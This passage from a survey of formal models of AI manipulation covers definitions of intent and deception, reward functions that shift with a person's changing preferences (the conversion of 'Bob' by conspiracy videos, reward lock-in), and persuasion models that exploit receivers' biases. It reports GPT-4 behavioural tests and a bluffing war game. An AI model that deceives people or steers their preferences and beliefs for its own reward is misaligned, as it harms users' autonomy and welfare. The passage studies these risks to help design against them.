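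Under the manipulative policy, the system intends people to watch. Showing everyone comedy would earn only ½ on average, because drama fans would leave. If drama fans were certain to watch anyway, showing everyone comedy would also earn 1, so making them watch is part of the reason for the policy. Comparing the policy with showing everyone drama gives the same result for comedy fans. The arithmetic is identical for the helpful policy, so both systems intend people to watch, and the definition does not distinguish the system that manipulates them from the one that doesn't.

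Ward and colleagues' definition does handle accidents well. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender more reward than anything it could do itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the intended outcome with the best one the agent considers possible, so under their definition the recommender intends people to fall asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this because their definition says an agent cannot intentionally cause what it believes it cannot influence. They also prove that the condition on the diagram for intent is the same as for a control incentive. There must be a path from the decision through the outcome to a reward.

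All this depends on the system's beliefs, which researchers usually cannot inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which checks whether the system acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed. They tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 this way. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

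In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, taken naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. In conversation, it is hard to guarantee an outcome without also changing what the system knows about the user.

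### Harm as a side effect

These definitions exclude side effects, however predictable. If the late-night feed gains from minutes watched and not from tiredness, then under them it does not intend its viewer to lose sleep. Criminal law, however, can count some side effects as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to distinguish direct intent, which covers aims and the necessary means to them, from oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent considers almost certain.

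Ashton's example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die, and they probably will not, because the bomb is unreliable. But if his plan succeeds, their deaths are virtually certain. Ashton concludes that the man obliquely intends to kill them, since the relevant probability is the chance of death given success. By the same reasoning, a feed that aimed to keep a viewer up, and predicted that she would be exhausted if it succeeded, would obliquely intend her exhaustion.

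Many recommenders make no such prediction. Ashton notes that some reinforcement learning methods choose actions without explicitly forecasting their results, so they may lack the foresight that the definition requires. Oblique intent still has a practical advantage because it can apply even when nobody knows the system's exact aim. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds it to two existing formal accounts without requiring knowledge of the actor's utility function.

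### Deceiving someone who reasons well

Deception combines intent with false belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise a definition that Ward and others had developed. A sender deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- the sender intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
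- the sender does not believe it.

An agent is said here to believe something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false.

Their worked example is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the sender knows which. The sender can defend or retreat, and the target then decides whether to attack. The sender gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak sender or not attacking a strong one.

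In equilibrium the sender always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Take a weak sender:

| Weak sender's move | Target attacks as usual | Target certain not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

The weak sender gets a utility of 2 from bluffing and 1 from honesty. If the target were certain not to attack, the sender would do better to retreat, so it bluffs to prevent an attack. The target acts as though the sender were strong, which the sender knows is false, so all three conditions hold.

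The target reasons correctly. Every sender defends, so the target learns nothing from seeing a defence, and holding back is right nine times out of ten. Even a perfect Bayesian would be deceived in the tenth case. Deception in this sense requires an information gap but not bounded rationality, so it cannot substitute for manipulation that works through a bias.

### Where the person's weakness would enter

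A control incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, since a system can imitate manipulative behaviour without the incentive, or have the incentive but fail to learn which behaviour would be rewarded. Removing the incentive does not remove the influence either. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train systems to disregard rewards gained through sensitive parts of a person's state, such as political beliefs. They acknowledge that these systems may still change those beliefs as a side effect, so the method is safe only if undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such influence.

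The results also depend on which variables the modeller puts in the diagram. Carroll and colleagues point out that the boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs is unclear, although a diagram needs separate nodes for them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the effect of the choice of variables with a runaway trolley that will stop only if it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death too.

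A deeper problem is that an arrow shows that one thing affects another, but not how. The arrow from recommendations to interests is the same whether the reader weighs good evidence or gives in to a craving, which is why the tampering tests flag a good language tutor. The tests can also miss the case of the viewer who meant to stop at eleven. Autoplay may exploit her present bias every night without changing her interests at all, in which case it increases her viewing time by the route that Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as safe. The utility nodes do not help detect this, because they represent the recommender's reward and not her welfare.

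*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) still lists manipulation, along with honesty and deception, among the concepts that researchers have made operational through the causal approach. Work on language models often starts from the person's reasoning instead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, in which exploiting biases is central, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

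The causal framework could represent a vulnerability. To illustrate an intervention on a variable, Ward and colleagues imagine replacing their recommender's user with one who is not tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches her preference. With this user, the helpful policy still earns 1, while the manipulative policy earns 0. The comparison distinguishes the two policies, which their definition of intent could not. But someone must first decide that watching comedy reflects a preference and watching addictive content reflects a weakness, because the recommender's data would record only that people watched both.

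## Decision models in which the AI can change what a person wants

It is harder to decide which of a person's wishes should count when the AI can change them. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome might have horrified her when she made the first request.

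### A reward function for each state of mind

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions and call the result a dynamic-reward MDP:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the sets of world states and system actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function for cognitive state $\theta$. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so an action can change what the person wants as well as what happens to her.

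A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues group these together because methods for learning what people want cannot reliably separate them. Such a method may infer that people like clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. The model therefore doesn't represent errors of reasoning separately. The viewer who resolves at dinner to stop at eleven, and at eleven wants another clip, has two reward functions. Unlike the present-bias formula, the dynamic-reward MDP doesn't explain why they differ.

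Each reward function also evaluates what happens while the person is in other cognitive states. For example, someone sober can have firm views about how friends should treat her when she is drunk. So different versions of a person can disagree about the same action at the same moment. A dynamic-reward MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal according to every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if some policy could bring the person into the corresponding cognitive state.

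In an ambiguous case, the designer has to choose an objective that determines whose evaluations count and when. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has chosen, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. The extra formal structure makes the need for this choice explicit, but it doesn't determine which objective to choose.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Their main example has two actions. The system can show Bob conspiracy videos, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or it can leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

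| | Leave Bob alone | Show him the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The natural Bob wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he lost interest. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

One objective that sounds fair is to let Bob judge each step as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

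$$U_{\text{RT}} = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1},$$

where $H$ is the horizon and $r_t$ is the score that $R_{\theta_t}$, the reward function Bob has at step $t$, gives to that step. Recommenders that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise something close to it, since each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. The first video reaches the natural Bob and costs 100 points. Every later one reaches a converted Bob and earns 100.

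| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show the videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

A system with a horizon of three or more steps will change what Bob wants, however strongly he objects at the start, because influencing him yields more reward from the third step on.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this because, if the numbers are right, the converted Bob gains more than the natural Bob loses. Carroll and colleagues answer that this treats a point for one Bob as equal to a point for the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. The scores are also open to a kind of strategic voting. The natural Bob could protect himself by making his objection larger as the horizon grows, but the converted Bob could then raise his own score, and so on without end.

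Their stronger reply is a case in which the two versions of a person agree. Suppose she gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but after being influenced she gives them 25 and 20 respectively. Both versions prefer being left alone by 5 points. Over two steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her first and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25. An AI that maximizes real-time reward would therefore influence her against the wishes of both versions, because the changed person scores both options higher.

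If the system always uses Bob's initial preferences, changing him no longer changes the standard, but the outcome depends on when it learned those preferences. If it learned what the natural Bob wants, it leaves him alone. If it learned his preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to show him the videos forever. If he recovered and objected, it would convert him again, because his new objection does not count. Relearning his preferences periodically may not free him, since a converted Bob will ask for the same thing each time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

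An assistant that always serves a person's initial preferences can even drive the person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. The assistant serves this ambition by motivating him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and no longer has the ambition. He would rate each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his initial preferences.

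### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues' baseline is an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system never does anything. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the person's sequence of cognitive states, written $\xi^\theta$, under that policy. A policy $\pi$ *influences* the person's reward function if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

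and an objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that is optimal for it does this.

An incentive for influence is a broader concept than a control incentive, which exists only if the system gains through the change in the person. Suppose a feed's inflammatory headline gets the same clicks from calm readers as from angry ones. The feed then has no control incentive over their mood. But if the headline is the best choice and makes readers angry, the feed still has an incentive for influence. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects on people are usually harmless.

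The definition is broad, but like the tampering tests, it can miss the late-night viewer. If she would have been tired at eleven anyway, her cognitive states follow the same course with or without autoplay, so the feed does not count as influencing her.

The definition also depends on what "doing nothing" means, which is unclear for a feed that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Simulations can instead use a recommender that picks items at random as the baseline.

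### How far ahead the system looks

Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons favour influence under fairly general conditions. Their Theorem 1 covers finite settings without randomness, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can never return from the second to the first. If changing the person would yield a higher long-run average real-time reward than any policy could earn without changing her, then every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough. This is because the gain accumulates over time and eventually exceeds the one-time loss from changing her. For example, if changing her loses 1,000 points and then brings in one extra point per step, a system that looks 2,000 steps ahead will change her.

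The theorem doesn't cover Bob because he recovers when the videos stop, although his arithmetic works the same way. Whether real people recover like this is an open empirical question. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that persisted for 14 days. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's value priorities shifted after they talked a problem through with a language model, but the shift had faded by the next task. A system that benefited from such a temporary shift would have to keep renewing it.

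Some researchers had recommended that designers keep horizons short, while others had found incentives for influence even at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system trained in episodes of ten steps will never carry out a plan that needs twenty, whether the plan is to teach a difficult concept or to wear down someone's resolve. A longer horizon can also make influence worth an initial loss, as it does in Bob's case from the third step. But it may also reveal losses that come late, and in those cases a short horizon is worse.

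Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose a trusting user spends 12 minutes on clickbait and 10 on ordinary news, while a user disillusioned by clickbait spends only 5 minutes on anything. A system that maximizes viewing time over one step shows clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait gets 12 + 5 = 17 minutes, and showing news twice gets 20. The best plan is news followed by clickbait, which gets 22, because a loss of trust after the last step doesn't reduce the total.

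The effects can combine so that influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Since different kinds of influence become worthwhile at different horizons, lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may lead the system to cultivate addiction instead.

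It can also be hard to say what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked videos by how much watching it predicted they would lead to over the whole session. Each choice looks short-sighted because the system took the video with the highest predicted score, but that score depended on what the system would recommend later. If engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on data from the latest version, they are in effect using a reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, this process would end at the policy a far-sighted system would choose.

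### Eight objectives

Because no horizon removes every incentive for influence, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything that happened | Ignores all earlier objections, and converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
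| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything that happens | Can lock Bob in, and turns Derek into an unhappy poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further than they would have alone, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided that the system does not alter how she develops | Forbids good influence as well as bad, and often leaves only inaction |
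| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, picked in advance | Somebody has to pick, and serving that version can still change the person, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these correspond to existing methods or proposals. For instance, training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster is a privileged reward.

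These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Derek's assistant ruins his life even though its objective takes no account of changes in his preferences. This rules out a hope common in work on the subject, that a system with such an objective will leave people's preferences alone.

### Giving every version of the person a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

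$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward expected from $\pi$ according to $R_\theta$. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that no other passing policy improves on for some version of the person without making it worse for another. The rule never compares one version's points with another's, so it avoids the dispute over whether Bob's two scales match.

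ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could talk Taylor into either career. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both, like the undecided Taylor, think that remaining undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either choice.

Bob's example shows why such cases may be rare. Any policy that ever shows him a video scores lower than inaction by the natural Bob's reward function, so the natural Bob vetoes everything except inaction. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five main worked examples, ParetoUD recommends whatever they have defined as inaction. A single version of a person can block a policy, even if the policy would never bring that version about. A more persuasive system could make more versions reachable, each with a veto. Carroll and colleagues accept that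 the rule is too cautious for many uses, but suggest that designers might ask whether to build a system at all if it has no unambiguously good action available.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction in many real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to limit it. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but the difference it makes to her preferences has to stay within a budget. They measure this difference as

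$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

the distance between her expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. One limit applies to each step and another to the total.

Designers can choose a baseline that suits the setting. For educational software, the baseline might be a human tutor. A good language-tutoring program then need not use much of the budget, even though the user-tampering test would flag it. But the formula compares averages. If a policy is equally likely to push someone to either political extreme, her expected position may stay in the centre and $\Delta$ may be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole distributions, so it would detect this influence, but it does not measure how large the influence is.

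Two of Kanwal and Tran's further conditions bear on people whose wishes conflict. The first is that the system must keep a person's immediate urges from conflicting much with her deeper commitments, which should protect the late-night viewer. But the system could also meet this condition by persuading her to stop caring about sleep, so the budget has to prevent that. The second is that the person must endorse the history when she looks back at the end. A converted Bob would gladly do so because he would judge it by his changed preferences, which is also why final reward fails. The proposal is a framework without experiments, and it leaves open the distance measure, the baseline and the size of the budget.

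*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions and social networks. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar extension, in which the changing reward function represents the combined preferences of a group.

### Which influence is manipulation?

A measure of influence, like an arrow in a causal diagram, does not show whether a person changed because of good evidence, a false belief or fear. This matters in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, in which a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. This policy satisfies ParetoUD, since no reachable version of him rates it below inaction,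 even though it works by frightening him. On Noggle's account, it would be manipulation if the system's designer thought the danger did not warrant the fear. Carroll and colleagues label the policy hard to assess.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example also fit an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, so the numbers alone are not enough to answer such questions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral preferences shift over time, argues that designers need to understand the mechanism behind a shift before deciding whether an AI system should follow it. A person may have deliberated further, or may just have answered less carefully the second time.

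*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with language models, using a rubric to judge from what users write whether a change of values is distortion or legitimate development. The change counts as distortion only if there is explicit evidence that the AI caused it, for example when a user later describes feeling "talked into" a moral position. It counts as legitimate development if the new position fits the user's deeper commitments. Unlike the formal models, the rubric considers how the values changed as well as the result. But it relies on users regretting the change and saying so, so it would miss the converted Bob, who is happy with his videos.

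## Models of persuading people who update or choose imperfectly

A system can benefit from people's actions by choosing what they learn, without changing what they want. Economists study this with models of persuasion, in which a *sender* designs the information and a *receiver* acts on it. The standard model is a useful starting point because it assumes that the receiver reasons perfectly, so none of the sender's gains can come from the receiver's biases.

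### Persuading a perfect reasoner

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the model with a prosecutor and a judge. Both think a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction either way. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must report the result honestly. If the investigation settled every case, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, and since half of them are guilty, the judge convicts them all. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she is still making the best decision she can.

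The prosecutor has to commit to his method before he sees the evidence. If he could suppress results he disliked, the judge would trust his reports less. Software that applies one fixed rule to every case comes fairly close to this commitment if users know the rule or can learn how accurate it is.

The other constraint comes from Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the signals $s$ that the sender might send, the posterior must equal the prior:

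$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{guilty} \mid s) = P(\text{guilty}).$$

In this example, the judge assigns a 50% probability of guilt to 60% of defendants and a probability of zero to the other 40%, which averages to the 30% the judge started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can produce any distribution of beliefs in a perfect reasoner as long as those beliefs average to the starting probability.

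The same method works on the online shopkeeper who receives fraud warnings. He initially puts the chance that an order is fraudulent at 25%, and he asks for extra verification once he thinks it is at least 60%. That threshold would suit someone who saves €20 by verifying a fraudulent order and loses €30 by verifying an honest one. Suppose the marketplace wants him to verify as many orders as possible. Without warnings he verifies none, because 25% is below his threshold.

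The marketplace's best rule is to flag every fraudulent order and as many honest ones as he will tolerate. Out of 1,200 orders, 300 are fraudulent. If the marketplace flags these and 200 honest ones, exactly 60% of flagged orders are fraudulent, so he verifies all 500. The marketplace's success rate is

$$\frac{\text{prior}}{\text{posterior needed}} = \frac{0.25}{0.60} \approx 0.42.$$

The shopkeeper saves 300 × €20 = €6,000 on the fraudulent orders and loses 200 × €30 = €6,000 on the honest ones, so he is no better off than if the marketplace had told him nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is typical. When the sender's best signal leaves the receiver uncertain, it leaves her indifferent between two actions, because stronger evidence would not help the sender.

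Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. The shopkeeper knows the rule and makes no mistake, so the marketplace is not exploiting a bias or hiding its influence. Klenk would probably still call it manipulation, because the marketplace chose its warnings for their effect on the shopkeeper's behavior.

### How a bias can protect or expose

If the shopkeeper under-reacts as in the model by Pan and colleagues, putting a weight of only $\alpha$ on the Bayesian posterior, the sender has to produce a posterior of

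$$\text{prior} + \frac{\text{threshold} - \text{prior}}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ this comes to 0.25 + 0.35/0.7 = 0.75. The marketplace can now flag only 100 honest orders along with the 300 fraudulent ones. It succeeds a third of the time, and the shopkeeper ends up €3,000 better off.

Pan and colleagues consider weights only up to 1, but we can put a larger one into the formula. Suppose a shopkeeper over-reacts with a weight of 1.4, and we set his belief to zero whenever the formula gives a negative value. He verifies an order once the true chance of fraud reaches 0.25 + 0.35/1.4 = 0.50. The marketplace can then flag 300 honest orders, and he loses €3,000.

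| Shopkeeper | True chance of fraud when he acts | Orders he verifies, out of 1,200 | Gain compared with no warnings | Gain compared with accurate warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reacts (weight 0.7) | 75% | 400 | +€3,000 | −€3,000 |
| Perfect Bayesian (weight 1) | 60% | 500 | €0 | −€6,000 |
| Over-reacts (weight 1.4) | 50% | 600 | −€3,000 | −€9,000 |

All three shopkeepers believe that they break even on flagged orders. Only the Bayesian is right.

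Pan and colleagues prove that, for any number of states and actions, a receiver who under-reacts to evidence is never worse off than he would be with no information. His belief always lies between the prior and the true posterior, so if the evidence persuades him to change his action, it is even stronger than he thinks. A receiver who over-reacts may act on evidence that doesn't justify it, because the true posterior lies closer to the prior than his belief does.

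One natural test of exploitation is whether the sender would have behaved differently if the receiver had no bias. By this test, the marketplace exploits both biased shopkeepers, because it changes its rule for each of them, but the bias hurts only one. A test based on harm needs a baseline. Compared with silence, the marketplace harms only the shopkeeper who over-reacts, but compared with flagging all the fraudulent orders and no others, it harms all three shopkeepers.

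Pan and colleagues motivate weights below 1 with research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to discount advice from software. Whether people give advice too little or too much weight may depend on the software and the subject, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether real users are protected from manipulation or exposed to it.

### Learning someone's bias from what he does

A marketplace that doesn't know a shopkeeper's weight in advance can learn about it by varying the strength of its warnings and watching whether he verifies the flagged orders. From each order, it learns only whether a warning of that strength was enough to make him verify.

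The marketplace could look for the shopkeeper's weight by binary search, repeatedly trying the middle of the range of possible weights and discarding the half that his response rules out. But it loses much more when its rule falls slightly short of the true chance of fraud he needs than when it slightly overshoots. Suppose his weight is 0.7, so that he verifies an order only if that chance is at least 75%. A rule that brings it to 80% gets him to verify 31% of orders instead of 33%, while a rule that brings it only to 70% gets him to verify none.

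Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with warnings known to be strong enough and weakens them in equal steps until a flagged order fails to produce a verification. It then returns to the last strength that worked and continues with much smaller steps. The step size starts at ½ and is squared after each round, giving ¼, then 1/16 and 1/256. A shop owner who doesn't know what a customer would pay faces a similar problem, because a price that is slightly too low loses a few cents, while one that is slightly too high loses the sale.

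The standard measure of such an algorithm is its *regret*, the total it loses over $T$ rounds compared with a sender that knew the bias from the start. Binary search has regret of order $\log T$, while the safer algorithm has regret of order $\log\log T$, which grows much more slowly. With logarithms to base 2, $\log\log T$ is about 4.3 for a million rounds and 5.3 for a trillion. The actual loss is this number multiplied by a constant that depends on the setting but not on $T$. Pan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than this, so a sender that doesn't know the bias always loses something, but very little per round.

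The under-reacting shopkeeper loses money when the marketplace learns how much he under-reacts. A cautious marketplace that flagged only fraudulent orders would leave him with the full €6,000. Once it knows how much he under-reacts, he keeps only €3,000.

Yet people sometimes do worse with a sender that doesn't know their bias. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the receiver's prior is 10%, and she can do nothing, take a moderate step that benefits her if her belief is above 20%, or take a drastic step that benefits her if it is above 50%. The sender most wants the drastic step. If it mistakes her for a Bayesian, it aims for a posterior of 50%. With a weight of 0.2, her belief rises only to 18%, so she does nothing and gains nothing. A sender that knew her weight would give her much stronger evidence for the moderate step, and she would gain a third of a point on average. With a weight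 of one third, she does better with the mistaken sender, gaining 0.30 on average instead of 0.25.

The algorithm assumes that the receiver's bias stays fixed and that he responds honestly to each warning. A shopkeeper who realised that the marketplace was testing him could ignore weak warnings so that it would send him strong ones.

### Other distortions of belief

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that the same mathematics can handle many ways of misreading evidence besides under-reaction. The method applies whenever a person's belief is a fixed function of the prior and the correct posterior, whatever form that function takes. The sender can work out which correct posterior produces which action, then plan as if the person were Bayesian.

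One widely used rule of this kind, due to the economist David Grether, is

$$\text{belief} \propto \text{prior}^{\,a} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,b}.$$

If $a$ is below 1, the person neglects base rates, giving too little weight to how common something was to begin with. A shopkeeper with $a = ½$ and $b = 1$ treats 1 to 3 odds of fraud as 1 to 1.73. He will verify an order when the true chance of fraud is only 46%, so he loses money.

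De Clippel and Zhang prove that a sender does not always prefer a receiver who reasons badly. For any two different rules of this type whose distortion can be reversed, which one the sender prefers depends on the situation. In one example, Abe investigates a new venture for a manager, who may put Abe in charge, put Bob in charge or drop the idea. Abe wants the job only if the venture is likely to succeed, but if the news is too good, the manager will pick Bob. With a rational manager, Abe's reports must not put the chance of success above 80%. With one who under-reacts slightly, they can put it as high as 83%, so he can tell her more of the truth, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

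They also study a firm that advertises to a single customer. Suppose the product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the customer's alternative is worth 0.6. If she is Bayesian, the firm's best advertising persuades her to buy whenever quality exceeds 0.2, and on average she gains nothing. If she instead has a grudge against the brand, so that a third of her belief stays fixed on an average quality of 0.2, the firm can persuade her only when quality exceeds 0.6, which is exactly when she should buy. A bias in favour of the brand makes her lose on average. But a strong enough grudge also hurts her, because it stops her from buying even excellent products.

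The most dangerous error in this literature may be *correlation neglect*, in which a person treats repeated evidence as independent. De Clippel and Zhang's method does not cover it, because the person's belief depends on the number of messages as well as on what they jointly show. Suppose the marketplace shows the same warning in ten places, and the shopkeeper counts it as ten separate findings. The marketplace can flag 86% of honest orders, which makes each copy very weak evidence, and he will still verify every flagged order. He verifies about 90% of the 1,200 orders and loses about €17,000. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a sender facing such a person can get almost any outcome it wants by using enough copies.

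### Evidence in instalments

Unlike a Bayesian, someone who updates imperfectly may reach a different conclusion when evidence arrives piece by piece than when it arrives all at once, which gives the sender another means of influence. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) lets the sender send two messages before the receiver acts and assumes that the receiver updates after each.

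For example, the shopkeeper who neglects base rates raises his estimate of fraud from 25% to 37% after an empty first message, even though it contains no evidence. He starts from that higher estimate when he reads the second message, and again pulls it towards even odds. The marketplace can then get him to verify when the true chance of fraud is 40%, down from 46% with a single message.

Kobayashi proves that, under some regularity conditions, timing is irrelevant in every situation only if the person's rule is *divisible*, meaning that it gives the same belief whether the person processes two signals together or one after the other. Someone who exaggerates the strength of all evidence, with $a = 1$ and $b$ above 1 in Grether's formula, has a divisible rule. The linear rule in Pan and colleagues' model is not divisible. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das find that senders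 in many standard settings gain by splitting up the information they give such receivers. The gain is small for the shopkeeper with a weight of 0.7. Two well-chosen warnings in a row would get him to act at a true chance of fraud of about 74% instead of 75%.

This matters when extending the analysis from warning labels to conversation, where people receive information over many turns. A single-message model could understate the sender's influence.

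### Noisy choices

A person can also form the right belief and then choose unreliably. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2023) study a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule but chooses between two actions according to the logit formula. Once evidence is strong enough to make a perfectly reliable receiver act, strengthening it further has no effect on her choice. But stronger evidence keeps raising the probability that a noisy receiver acts, so the sender has a reason to provide it.

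With the shopkeeper's stakes in euros, the marketplace does best with warnings that are right about 67% of the time if reliability is $\rho = 1$, and about 85% of the time if $\rho = 0.1$. Feng and colleagues prove the general result that the best rule reveals less to a more rational receiver. As with under-reaction, the sender has to be more informative when the receiver is noisy, although a noisy receiver also makes more mistakes of her own.

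Their proof applies when the sender cares only about what the receiver does and not about the facts. The best rule is then *censorship*, in which the sender reveals each unfavourable state but sends the same signal for all the favourable ones. A sender that doesn't know how noisy the receiver is can use the censorship rule designed for a perfectly rational receiver and still get at least half of what it could have got had it known. But if the sender's payoff also depends on the facts, as when a video platform earns more from some videos than others, no rule has such a guarantee.

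Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, model imprecision more cautiously, without a formula for mistakes. They assume only that the receiver picks some action that is nearly as good as the best one, and the sender plans for whichever of these actions is worst for the sender. They show that the standard solution is fragile, using the example of a seller whose apples are good a third of the time. The seller promises to call every good apple "probably good", along with just under half of the bad ones. A buyer who gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 on a bad one will then buy the apples called "probably good". If she thinks that 32% of the apples are good, instead of a third, she never buys.

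A sender that worries about this has to leave a margin, so the shopkeeper again benefits from his imprecision. If he might pass up a gain of up to €5, the marketplace has to bring the true chance of fraud to at least 70% to be sure that he verifies.

### Inattentive receivers

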